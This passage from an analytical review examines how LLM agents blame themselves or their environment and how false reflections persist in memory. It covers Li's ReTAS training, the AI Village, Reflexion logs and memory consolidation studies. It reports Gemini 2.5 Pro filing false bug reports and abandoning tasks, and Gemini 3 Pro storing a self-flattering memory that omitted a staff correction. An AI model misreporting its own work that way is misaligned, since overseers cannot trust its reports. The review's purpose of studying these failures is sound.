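On FinQA, the improvement is large by any comparison. On Spider, 672 of the 1,034 cases were correct, so a program that always answered "correct" would beat ReTAS. Overall accuracy on Spider is therefore poor evidence that a model can tell an internal cause from an external one.

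The Spider figures show a weakness in ordinary reflection. The untrained model was 33 per cent accurate on a set where 65 per cent of cases were correct, so it must have failed to recognise at least 49 per cent of the correct cases, and more if it labelled any of the incorrect ones rightly. In the Reflexion experiments, an agent without tests similarly kept editing code that already worked. A model that diagnoses failures where there are none can write false notes about itself or its surroundings, whichever it tends to blame.

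The externalising shifts in this part are not comparable with those on the ambiguous records, because the two-role prompts explicitly made the executor defensive and the observer critical. Some of the 22.7 per cent therefore comes from the model following instructions. The drop to 5.4 per cent shows that training can override such a role. That is useful in systems that assign roles, but it is weaker evidence about the bias of an agent with neutral instructions.

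Li and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. Without the label reward, the externalising shift rose to 16.8 per cent on FinQA and 27.2 per cent on Spider. Both figures exceed those for fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning for format and right answers seems to have made blame depend more on the role. Removing the answer reward had a similar effect (15.9 and 22.8 per cent), which is harder to explain because the model was still rewarded for the right label. The figures have no error bars, so small differences between them may be noise.

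The training partly carried over to the ambiguous records. After training on FinQA, the model's externalising shift with other agents was 11 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the original Qwen3-4B. With human users, it blamed the agent less often than the other models in the comparison. Li and colleagues regard this as a fairer division of responsibility, but the records have no true answer to check this against.

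In a simulated negotiation, arguing about blame reduced a Qwen3-4B seller's profit. The seller made a total of $157 without reflection, $164 when it reflected alone, and $135 when it debated responsibility with a reviewer. It made $168 with the three-step method, which is too close to the result of reflecting alone to be strong evidence that the method works better.

### The weak human precedent

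Li and colleagues describe the actor-observer asymmetry as well established in people, but one of the works they cite for this, a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologist Bertram Malle, found almost no asymmetry on average. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) report in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* that the average difference between actors and observers across the 173 studies in the meta-analysis was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. Correcting for possible publication bias brought it to zero.

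The average combines two opposite effects, since the predicted asymmetry appeared for negative events and reversed for positive ones. The benchmark contains only failures, so its results are compatible with the human ones but can't show which bias explains them. People with a self-serving bias blame the situation for their failures and take credit for their successes, while under the classic asymmetry they would attribute both to the situation. Adding records of successful tasks to the benchmark would distinguish the two.

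The meta-analysis also found the asymmetry in studies that used hypothetical events, and Malle and colleagues treat that result as a possible artefact. All 200 records in the benchmark are invented, so its results could have the same problem. But the human effect was larger, at 0.32 standard deviations, in the 20 studies that let people explain events in their own words. Agents write their reflections in free text, so a forced choice might miss some of the effect.

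Malle and colleagues then ran six studies and found no evidence for the classic asymmetry. Actors and observers did differ in how they explained intentional actions, for example in whether they gave the person's reasons ("she thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy") or the background to those reasons ("she is lazy"). The researchers' theory keeps the ordinary division into internal and external causes for unintended events, so that division suits a missed click better than a deliberate decision to email the claim.

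### Sharing credit and blame

A test of self-serving bias needs successes as well as failures, and *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) included both. The study paired 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, in a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine locations. Those further out held larger rewards but carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result. Each player then rated its own share of the credit or blame on a five-point scale from 0 to 1.

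Egocentric bias was measured as the average credit a player claimed after a reward minus the average blame it accepted after an attack. It was 0.081 for people and 0.031 for agents, so agents favoured themselves less by this measure.

The agents' bias was smaller than people's, but this may be more because they used the scale cautiously than because they were fairer. They gave the middle answer, an even split, in 74 per cent of rounds and never took all the responsibility. On average, people used four of the scale's five points and agents used about two. Relative to the variation between individuals, the bias was almost the same size, at 0.48 standard deviations for people and 0.43 for agents.

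People and agents also differed in which players showed the bias. Among people, it was strongest in those who had made the safer choice, who claimed 0.469 of the credit but accepted only 0.300 of the blame. Safer agents claimed and accepted nearly equal shares (0.434 and 0.430), while riskier agents claimed 0.656 of the credit but accepted 0.568 of the blame. Okada and colleagues tested a single model and induced its attitudes to risk through prompts, so other models may well behave differently.

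### Role, partner and position

Li and colleagues' results make it likely that whether an agent blames itself or its surroundings depends on its role, its partner and the model. They count against any general rule that agents excuse themselves. The effect of role has the best support, because the record stayed fixed while the role changed. Experiments with planted faults help test the effects of partner and model, and they also show how easily the effect of an agent's position can be mistaken for self-interest.

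Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, planted faults in a simulated rehabilitation clinic and had its agents vote on who was to blame. In 50 trials, a parent was at fault, alone or with others, for pressing the team to exceed the safe number of sessions. Agents on GPT-OSS 20B never identified the parent, those on GPT-OSS 120B did so 5 times, and those on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 31 times. This resembles GPT-5.1's reluctance to blame human users, but here the researchers knew the parent was at fault, so not blaming the parent was an error.

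The agents could still recognise outside causes after reflecting on their own conduct. When each DeepSeek agent wrote a private assessment of itself and the others before voting, the group identified a faulty sensor in all 10 trials, up from 1. When a parent was the only culprit, the group's success rose from none to all 10. Across nine combinations of model and test, writing private assessments improved accuracy by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Letting the agents read each other's assessments then reduced accuracy by 12.9 points, as they converged on the same, often innocent, suspect.

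In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) found that agents appeared strongly inclined to excuse themselves. Six agents, each working for a different company, handled successive steps of a supply chain, and a fault entered at one known step. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents located the fault correctly 63.8 per cent of the time when it began at another company and 18.5 per cent when it began at their own. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the figures were 37.2 and 6.1 per cent.

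But an agent at the faulty step sees the defect in the material it receives, so it assumes the problem started earlier. Arslan checked this by giving all six steps to one company, which left no other company to blame. Accuracy one step after the fault still ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 per cent, depending on where the fault had entered. Dividing the chain among three companies made little difference at matching positions. The evidence the agents could see was enough to explain the pattern, without any loyalty to their own company. An agent that sees its own clicks but not the server's logs is in a similar position, and its notes may be biased in one direction for the same reason.

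Once an agent has written down what it blames, later readers tend to accept its judgement. Arslan gave an auditing model the reports of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents, which included a line naming the suspected step. When none of the agents had named the right step, the auditor found it in 4.1 per cent of cases. Deleting that line but keeping the observations raised this to 45.2 per cent. When one of the agents had named the right step, the same deletion lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent.

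## How beliefs about self and environment feed each other over time

An agent often reads its own earlier conclusions. If it stores the note "this site is broken" and reads it before its next visit, it has a reason to blame the site for the next failed click as well. After enough failures, it may start to describe itself as an agent that cannot work here, or as the one who keeps track of what is broken. That description can then affect how it explains later failures.

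The best documented long case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that joined the AI Village in April 2025. AI Digest, a research initiative that follows AI capabilities, runs the Village. It sets a group of agents open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity, and gives each one a computer, internet access and a shared chat. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), after about 40 actions an agent adds what it wants to keep to a memory file, and if the file has grown past its limit, the agent rewrites it to be shorter. The next session's prompt includes the file. A belief in the file therefore reaches the prompt every session until the agent removes it, whereas a note in Smallville had to score well to be included. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, adds that the rewrites tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts attached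 to them.

AI Digest also publishes a page on each goal. The staff's messages on these pages are verbatim, but a Claude model wrote the account of what happened, which comes with a warning that it might contain mistakes.

### From misclicks to a trapped agent

Gemini's first serious problem seems to have been a real bug. In June 2025, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*, its clicks stopped registering in Firefox. It searched the browser's source code from the command line, traced the fault to the component that draws pages, and fixed it by turning off hardware acceleration. Finding this bug gave Gemini some reason to suspect others.

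The next goal was to open an online shop and make the most profit. Gemini spent much of the following two weeks clicking the wrong things and recording the results as bugs, such as a dead "Publish" button and a drawing program that kept opening. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the bugs logged in Gemini's memory made it expect the next misclick to be a bug too. So far, this was ordinary error and not yet contamination, because mistaken notes about the environment were reinforcing mistaken beliefs about the environment.

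On 9 July, Gemini's belief that a website was broken also changed its view of what it was able to do, so a belief about its environment shaped a belief about itself. It published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI", although its first shop had been online for several days and it went on to make four sales.

The next day, a staff member found that Gemini's clicks were landing in the wrong places because it was misusing the tool that gives a button's screen coordinates. Gemini accepted this diagnosis in its own account, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, but blamed its later problems on further bugs in other platforms. It also suggested giving its $22 profit to a project for browser stability. The human editors corrected several of its claims but confirmed that the software running its terminal had once been at fault.

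The editors' corrections also contradict one of the machine-written summaries. The timeline on AI Digest's website states that Gemini never managed to list a product. Details in these summaries that no other source confirms, including several below, deserve some doubt.

### The agent who documents the failures

In the first week of September 2025, the agents were supposed to hold debates. Midweek, Adam, the Village's director, reminded them that nearly all their earlier "bugs" had been misclicks or misunderstandings. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* reports that they then dropped the debates and documented bugs instead. They could not reproduce 48 per cent of the bugs they tested. The other 52 per cent aren't confirmed faults, since the same agents ran the tests. Gemini repeatedly tried to file a report on the state of the platform and took each failure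 as more proof that the platform was unstable.

*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes how this led Gemini to become a self-appointed "Bug Czar", as Kozobarich and Horwitz call it. They are outside observers who have watched the Village for many hours. Gemini led the other agents through a week-long session that listed 26 bugs, and it gave its failures names such as "the Paperclip-Labyrinth".

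Here beliefs about self and environment seem to have influenced each other. Gemini's belief that the platform was failing gave it a role, and that role then gave it a reason to treat each failed click as a discovery about the platform. The first influence is fairly plain in what Gemini wrote. The second is an interpretation, because an agent with no such role might have blamed the platform just as often.

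When staff asked the agents to give each other "therapy" in late September, Gemini admitted to a habit of diagnosing platform bugs when it should have looked for workarounds. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) records that on 6 October Adam told the agents the bugs were "not real". That same week, Gemini reportedly mistook a pop-up window in Gmail for a bug when it had probably clicked the wrong thing. Its accurate description of the habit was in its history but made no visible difference to this judgement. But AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* mentions so many unresponsive buttons and typing failures that its summary calls the line between user error and real faults blurry.

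### A correction, two rewritten memories and a relapse

By December, Gemini 2.5 Pro was compiling an "Atlas of Friction" and the newer Gemini 3 Pro was building similar lists. On 9 December, Adam wrote to all the agents that unexpected behaviour nearly always came from their own wrong inputs, and that the two Geminis were particularly likely to misread such behaviour. In a response quoted in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that its "systemic failures" were probably user errors and that it should immediately stop documenting them.

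Here, a change in beliefs about the self warrants a change in beliefs about the environment, as learning the true misclick rate did in the earlier calculation. But Gemini went further in its memory, where it titled the event "The Great Misinterpretation" and wrote that the message had "fundamentally invalidated my entire operational framework". The evidence supported only the conclusion that most of the reported bugs were misclicks.

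Gemini 3 Pro did not rely on what Adam said and asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, which the volunteer couldn't do. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini 3 Pro then stored a memory that it had disproved the bugs itself through rigorous testing, with no mention of Adam. This is partly true, since it did ask for the test. The agent's flattering belief about itself seems to have distorted its beliefs about its environment, in this case its record of what other people did. Nobody tested whether that was the cause, and a careless summary could also have left Adam out. Either way, an agent that reads this memory would conclude that its own judgement caught the error, when its judgement had been the problem.

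Gemini 3 Pro also wrote a guide with the rule "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." This rule is a better default than the Atlas, but it is just as general, and it would mislead an agent when the environment actually failed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro relapsed within days. In a chess tournament that began on 15 December, it asked staff for help with "game-breaking bugs". When they told it to do its best with workarounds, it withdrew and appointed itself historian of the event. Claude Opus 4.5 was having similar trouble with the same website. According to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, Claude failed to make a move through the web page in 28 consecutive sessions, then switched to sending moves as commands and finished with 91 moves. Gemini recorded those successful moves as proof of "the platform's complete collapse", which is what one would expect if its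 role as historian was shaping how it interpreted events.

### How the belief reached other agents

Tekofsky reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude agents, which they regard as the Village's steadiest, stop attempting tasks they were technically able to do. Another agent's message about the environment reduced what the Claudes tried to do. This is a case of beliefs about the environment changing beliefs about the self only if the Claudes also came to think less of their own abilities. The observers infer that they did from their inactivity, but an agent that believes the platform is broken has no reason to try, however capable it thinks it is.

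Some of the spread may have been reasonable, because all the agents used similar computers and one agent's report of a fault was relevant to the rest. The mistake was to count each agent's agreement as a separate observation when most of them were repeating Gemini.

Kozobarich describes a case in the opposite direction, in which an agent misrecorded a real fault in the environment as another agent's dishonesty. In a game with secret saboteurs, a Claude agent suffered a technical failure and the others voted it out. A staff member explained the next day that the fault had been real. The agents let their vote stand, and one later recorded in memory that the agent they voted out had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

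### From bugs to an enemy, and nine minutes of argument

In March 2026 the agents tested a role-playing game they had built. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that creating a character was impossible, then admitted 14 minutes later that only its own computer had the problem. AI Digest's *Test your game* (2026) attributes most of that week's trouble to an outdated copy of the game in Gemini's browser. Gemini nevertheless announced that it was in "total operational paralysis" and would wait for outside help. This is the clearest case in the record of a belief about the environment leading to a belief about the self, since Gemini responded to a local, repairable fault by saying that it could do nothing at all.

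Over the following months Gemini began to interpret bugs as attacks. On 25 May it reported a probable disk fault as a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack". By June it had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary, and kept repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken". When a web search for firewall tools worked normally, Gemini concluded that the adversary was filtering searches by keyword and that the precise wording of its own query had got past the filter. It now treated both failed and successful searches as evidence of an adversary. The repeated phrase suggests that Gemini also thought of itself as a sentry. That would be another case of its beliefs about itself influencing its beliefs about its environment, but Gemini could have interpreted the searches this way just because it already believed in an adversary.

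On 22 June staff asked all the other agents to help, and to stay true to what they thought was real. Several told Gemini that it might be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections it had found were normal firewall behaviour. Gemini agreed to leave the firewall alone and run two harmless tests, fetching a web page and simulating a software installation. Both worked, and Gemini formally retracted the theory of an adversary.

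AI Village's staff post *Saving Gemini* reports that the whole turnaround took nine minutes. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) gives about three hours, but its machine-written story also covers installing a program and publishing a website. Gemini cited the two tests in its retraction, so observation seems to have mattered as well as persuasion. Because about fifteen agents were talking to Gemini at once, nobody can say how much the tests and the persuasion each contributed.

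The retraction was still in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and a week later. Gemini again accepted the Village's goals, which it had neglected while it fought the adversary, but it was no better at achieving them, and the staff write that "everything is now a bug". After the correction, it no longer believed in the adversary but still habitually blamed the computer. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that two days after the retraction, Gemini sent identical calls for help about a frozen computer until an administrator came, though that fault may well have been real.

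AI Digest's public profile of Gemini, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, says that the retraction "didn't hold for long", but gives no date. This line is machine-written. It fits the staff's account if the belief came back after the first week, or if the profile counts later bug reports as a return of the belief. Gemini spent most of the summer and autumn writing fiction and poetry. In November it reported that the search and filters on a site were completely broken, then conceded that its testing method was flawed. According to the profile, Gemini's difficulties with typing and browsers were real, but it blamed the tool before checking.

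The profile also shows the opening of Gemini's memory from late November 2026, which mentions no adversary. In it, Gemini describes itself as a writer who has become an engineer, and traces its way of working to a critical failure of the graphical interface that "forced me to develop a resilient, command-line-only workflow". Gemini's belief about its environment had again shaped its belief about itself, since it credited a supposed fault in the interface with giving it a good quality. In 2025, staff had never persuaded Gemini for long that its failures were its own fault, but in this memory it blames four failed code submissions on its own overconfidence.

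### One agent with one memory

Almost everything known about this case comes from people who watched it. Kozobarich and Horwitz say that their essay is far from rigorous, and Tekofsky calls the Village a source of existence proofs, which can show that an agent may behave this way but not how often agents do. Each model has a single instance with a single memory, so nobody knows whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would develop the same beliefs or whether this one was following its own early notes. Nobody ran a second Gemini with the bug reports deleted, or another model with Gemini's memory file.

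Some of the faults were real, so Gemini was sometimes right, which gave it a reason to keep its theory. In 2025, the staff restarted its computer and explained the misclicks in the same intervention, so a later improvement could have come from either the restart or the explanation.

What Gemini believed is also uncertain. At one stage the problems were described as simple misclicks in its displayed reasoning, but Gemini still reported bugs in its chat messages and memory. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a second, smaller model was summarising the reasoning in its own style. If so, the displayed reasoning is poor evidence of Gemini's beliefs, and the memory is a better guide because Gemini would read and act on it next time.

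### Agents left without a task

Most of the Village's agents had a goal and a graphical interface to operate. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied agents with neither, running six models three times each for ten cycles. The prompt told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. They could write to a persistent memory and message a human operator. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a private note that became part of its next input.

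The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent invented a project and worked through it, such as designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in seven it developed theories about its own nature. The agent worked on projects in all the GPT-5 and o3 runs, and theorised about its own nature in all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs. The set-up probably encouraged the agent to focus on itself, because it had nothing to explore except its memory and an operator, and it read in its prompt that it existed in cycles.

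Agents working on a project logged tool errors and worked around them, while agents theorising about themselves made the errors part of their theories, describing a failed tool as an "existential stress test". In one of these runs, the operator questioned a link that Opus had drawn to a theorem in logic, and Opus concluded that it had a tendency towards "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections". A single outside correction had led to a belief about its own character, the same direction of influence as in Gemini's paralysis.

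A Gemini 2.5 Pro run shows how a self-description can survive contrary evidence. The agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but instead it opened its notes about itself. It decided that the action had been wrong but consistent with its nature, because it had wanted to consult its identity before acting. For the next test it predicted only the type of action, "internal reflection", which is much easier to get right.

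No agent complained about its tools in any of the 18 runs, including the three with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence that the Village agent's grievances came from its history rather than from the model's usual behaviour. But these agents had no screen to misclick on, and they ran for only ten cycles, compared with more than 2,000 hours in the Village.

Szeider also ran something close to a controlled experiment. At the end of each run, the model rated its own level of experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). Szeider then gave every model all 18 histories in turn, as if each were its own past. Each figure below is an average over three histories from the same model.

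| Model giving the rating | With its own history | Lowest with another model's history | Highest with another model's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.3 | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

Grok 4 denied having any experience when it read its own history, but rated itself near the top of the scale when it read Sonnet 4's. Overall, the history mattered almost as much as the model. The average rating ranged from 2.5 to 7.1 depending on whose history the model inherited, and from 1.6 to 6.9 depending on which model was answering.

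So a model's description of itself can change a great deal with the text in front of it. The histories contain the earlier model's statements about itself as well as tool results and the operator's messages, so the result doesn't cleanly measure how much the environment distorts a model's beliefs about itself. Some of the change may be reasonable, because a model that finds reports of experience in what seems to be its own past has evidence about itself, though that evidence is false.

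### Controlled evidence in each direction

A belief of inability forms and takes effect in two stages. The agent first records a failed attempt as a lasting statement about itself, then holds back on tasks it could do because of that statement. Wu and colleagues' "incapable" models, which held back on questions they could answer, are evidence for the second stage. The only evidence for the first stage is cases like Gemini's paralysis. Researchers could test this directly by introducing a fault that makes a task fail, letting the agent write a note about the failure, repairing the fault without telling the agent, and counting how often it then declines the task.

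The role swap by Li and colleagues is the closest controlled test of whether an agent's beliefs about itself affect its beliefs about its environment. Because the records were deliberately ambiguous, the test could not show a self-description making a model wrong about a fact. The evidence that a self-description would have this effect is weak. Wu and colleagues found that models' beliefs about themselves changed their willingness to answer much more than their knowledge, which fits Saxena and Upadhyay's result on tool use.

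General knowledge questions may be a poor test of this, though. A model has learned the capital of France from thousands of texts, and one sentence about itself is unlikely to change that belief. A belief about a particular button rests on a few ambiguous observations, so it is much easier to distort, as the misclick figures showed.

None of these studies measures both directions together. The evidence that the two can form a loop comes from the Village, mostly from one agent there. In this loop, the faults an agent thinks it sees in its environment shape its role, and that role leads it to find more faults.

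## False reflections that persist and grow more confident

After staff corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro's beliefs about bugs, new versions of those beliefs kept appearing in its notes. Logs of agents that repeatedly attempt a task are better evidence of how false notes persist, because the task stays the same and the log includes every note.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) searched the public logs of Reflexion, a design in which an agent writes a note after each failure, for what they call memory confabulation. In psychology, a confabulation is a false memory that a person reports sincerely. A confabulated reflection is a false account of a task or failure that an agent stores and acts on as if it had observed it. An ordinary hallucination may affect only one output, but Reflexion adds a confabulated reflection to the prompt for every new attempt, and the next note can build on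 it.

### Notes that stop changing

In these logs, an agent running on GPT-3.5 had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. It solved 84 of them at the first attempt, which left 50 tasks with at least one note. For each of these, Dixit and colleagues calculated a repetition rate:

repetition rate = (notes after the first that nearly copy an earlier note) / (number of notes − 1)

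Two notes count as near copies if a text-comparison program scores their similarity at 0.85 or more out of 1. The rate is the share of notes after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes five notes and two of the last four are near copies, the rate is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call an environment "frozen", meaning that the notes have stopped changing, when the rate is at least 0.5.

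By this measure, 16 of the 50 environments were frozen. They took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the other 34. Environments with higher repetition rates tended to take more trials (rank correlation 0.81).

Some of that correlation comes from the formula. An agent that succeeds after one failure has written only one note, so its rate is zero divided by zero. Given the average of 1.5 trials, this must apply to about half of the 34 environments or more. Each further failure also gives the agent another chance to repeat a note, so harder tasks could have higher rates even if the notes did no harm. The rate also doesn't measure whether notes are true, since an agent can repeat a correct one.

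Dixit and colleagues measured truth by checking whether each note named the object that the task was about, and counted the note as confabulated if it didn't. This test is crude, because "I should have searched the desk first" may be true without naming that object, and a note that names the right mug can still be wrong about which action caused the failure.

None of the 121 notes in the frozen environments named the right object. In the most extreme case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

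### Why exactly zero is suspicious

This could mean that the agent lost track of its goal in every frozen environment, even though each attempt began with the correct task description. A simpler explanation is that the researchers compared the notes with the wrong tasks. They took each target object from the directory name of a game file and had to match those files to the numbered environments in the logs. If the two lists were in different orders, the notes about the tomato could accurately describe a tomato task.

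The agent also seems to have solved most of these tasks. The results table lists a number of trials to solve for each environment, from 2 to 14, and these add up to 121, which is also the number of notes. The totals would match if the agent wrote one note after each failure and then succeeded. An agent that believed for six attempts that it had to heat a tomato would be unlikely to solve a task about a mug on the seventh.

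Dixit and colleagues contradict themselves on this point. In the same table, they give the total solved as 0 of 16, and they write that the agent solved none within ten trials, yet 12 of the 16 numbers are below ten. Elsewhere, they treat two of those numbers as showing when the agent succeeded. Shinn and colleagues reported that their agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks, so at most four tasks can have remained unsolved if these logs come from that experiment.

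In a rerun on the same 16 environments, all 142 notes by a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object. A better model should make fewer mistakes, but accuracy would also rise from 0 to 100 per cent if the labels were wrong for the old logs and right for the new ones.

Probability also favours a mismatch. If the agent really did forget the object in 80 per cent of frozen environments, the chance of it doing so in all 16 would be only about 3 per cent. If the labels were shuffled instead, and a wrong label fit the notes by chance one time in 20, there would be a 44 per cent chance of no matches in 16 environments. These assumed rates are only illustrative. In at least three environments, the notes had the right destination and only the object was wrong, which is some evidence against a mismatch. But many ALFWorld tasks share destinations, so a few matches could be chance.

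Someone could settle the question by comparing the line that begins "Your task is to" in each trajectory's log with the directory name for each of the 16 environments. Until then, the zero is poor evidence that agents forget their tasks. The finding that notes repeat doesn't depend on the labels.

### Runs without notes

A false note matters most if the agent would have done better without it. Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen environments, allowing up to ten attempts at each and deleting the memory before every attempt. The agent solved two environments, both of which required it to examine an object under a lamp. Each took one attempt, compared with seven and eight when the agent had its notes. It failed the other 14, which Dixit and colleagues conclude were too hard for it with or without memory.

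In the paper's own table, however, the agent had apparently solved ten of those 14 environments within ten trials when it had its notes. The notes may therefore have helped in ten environments and done harm in two. Alternatively, the model or the set-up may have changed since the original runs. A fair test would rerun both conditions several times each.

Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent even without memory. When Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, reran an agent that had no memory, it failed 9.7 per cent of the tasks it had solved in most earlier runs. They also examined 355 failures by agents with memory, all on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A judge model traced 52 per cent of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, and 20 per cent to an item that was wrong. So false notes do cause failures,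 but nearly half of these failures had no visible link to memory.

One of the wrong items, also about a lamp, was a rule that the task was complete once the object sat beside the lit lamp, although the run it was drawn from contradicted it.

### Replacing self-diagnosis with failures from the log

Dixit and colleagues attribute bad notes to bare pass-or-fail feedback, because an agent that learns only that it failed has to guess which of its actions was wrong. Their remedy is a program that extracts two kinds of failure from the trajectory: actions that got the reply "Nothing happens", and identical actions that the agent kept repeating. The prompt lists these failures and includes an instruction not to invent its own interpretation. The model then explains each listed failure and writes a new plan.

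They compared this with a milder change, in which the model still diagnosed itself but had to quote a failed step.

| Condition | Solved, of 16 | Notes naming the object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original notes | disputed | 0% | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, no memory | 2 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, must quote a failed step | 2 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, failures parsed from the log | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
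| GPT-4o-mini, original method | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

The drop in repetition from 0.64 to 0.10 is the most reliable gain, because it doesn't depend on the disputed labels. The rise to 86 per cent is much weaker evidence of improvement, because the new prompt states the task in the log's own words and asks for the exact objects, so the model only has to copy them. The count is also uncertain, because Dixit and colleagues report 156 notes but the number of trials in their table implies about 137.

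In the extra task it solved, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It had been following a search plan that didn't fit the room. Once the prompt listed the action that had failed, the agent looked for another lamp, and it solved the task in four trials. This example shows how listing a parsed failure in the prompt can help, but it is only one task.

GPT-4o-mini's notes were nearly as repetitive as GPT-3.5's, but they all named the right object, so an agent can keep repeating a note without being wrong about the task. GPT-4o-mini also made a new kind of mistake. It wrote its notes as numbered plans, and for nine trials in a row in one environment, it output lines of planning text as if they were actions.

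The method helped less with code. On four Python problems with repetitive notes, a parser extracted the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four before this change and two after it, but not the same two. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems at the first attempt and wrote no notes on them. The rate rose on the other two, from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

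The broader evidence against pass-or-fail feedback comes from comparing different kinds of task. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, 82 per cent of the environments with notes were frozen, compared with 32 per cent in ALFWorld and 17 per cent of Python problems, where tests show which input failed. More than half of the frozen WebShop notes described the failure without giving a cause, as in "I clicked the wrong item". Shopping and programming differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback, but it is consistent with Shinn and colleagues' finding that reflection without tests made an agent worse at programming.

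### A false goal in a Pokémon game

An agent can also act for hours on a false belief that came from its training. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes this happening when a program had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*. Every 100 turns, the program replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The model also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same material and tried to point out hallucinations.

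In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini decided several times that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

Google's researchers use the term "context poisoning" for cases where false information about the game gets into several parts of the prompt, such as the goals and the summary. They found it could take a very long time to undo. One reason may be that the copies look like independent evidence. For example, a goal of finding the tea and a summary that mentions the search for it seem to support each other, though both come from the same mistake.

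The second instance of Gemini was a poor safeguard, and the report lists it as one cause of such fixations. That isn't surprising, because it had the same training as the player and read the same text.

In a second run, the prompt told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore what it already knew about the game. The model avoided several earlier hallucinations but may have lost some useful knowledge. The report gives examples rather than counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

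In the search for tea, a single belief about the environment reinforced itself, without requiring the agent to hold a false belief about itself. The same thing happened in the first stage of Gemini's trouble with bugs in the AI Village.

### The same experience on different schedules

The Pokémon program's summaries of summaries are a form of consolidation, the rewriting of many memories into fewer, more general ones. If an agent gets worse after consolidation, the cause could be the original experience or the rewriting. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models good experience and changing only how the models consolidated it.

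Their clearest test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to turn into written lessons. The model either consolidated all the solutions in a single update or updated its lessons after each puzzle. It then attempted the same puzzles with the lessons in its prompt.

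After ten rounds of puzzle-by-puzzle updates, its accuracy had fallen from 100 to 52.6 per cent, or 10 of the 19. With single updates it stayed at or close to 100 per cent. (The abstract gives 54 per cent as the failure rate, but the main text and the figure put the success rate at about that level.)

Repeating the test ten times gave a smaller gap, with averages of 70.0 per cent for single updates and 55.8 per cent for puzzle-by-puzzle updates. The selection of puzzles probably inflated the starting figure of 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 may have solved some of the 19 by luck, and would have missed a few on a second attempt even with no memory.

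A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a cleaner comparison. Average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one round of consolidation and 38.5 per cent after ten. The puzzles and solutions were the same in every round, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop of nearly 17 points between the first round and the tenth.

In other environments, the lessons helped at first and later did harm. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the agent's score peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through the hundredth. In WebShop, its success rate was 64 per cent with lessons from 8 examples but 20 per cent with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. A developer who tests such a system only briefly may miss the decline.

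The decline also occurred in stronger models. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them a coding agent's tools and let them inspect, revise and delete their own memory over 400 steps. Each score is the percentage of 50 ARC-AGI puzzles the model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
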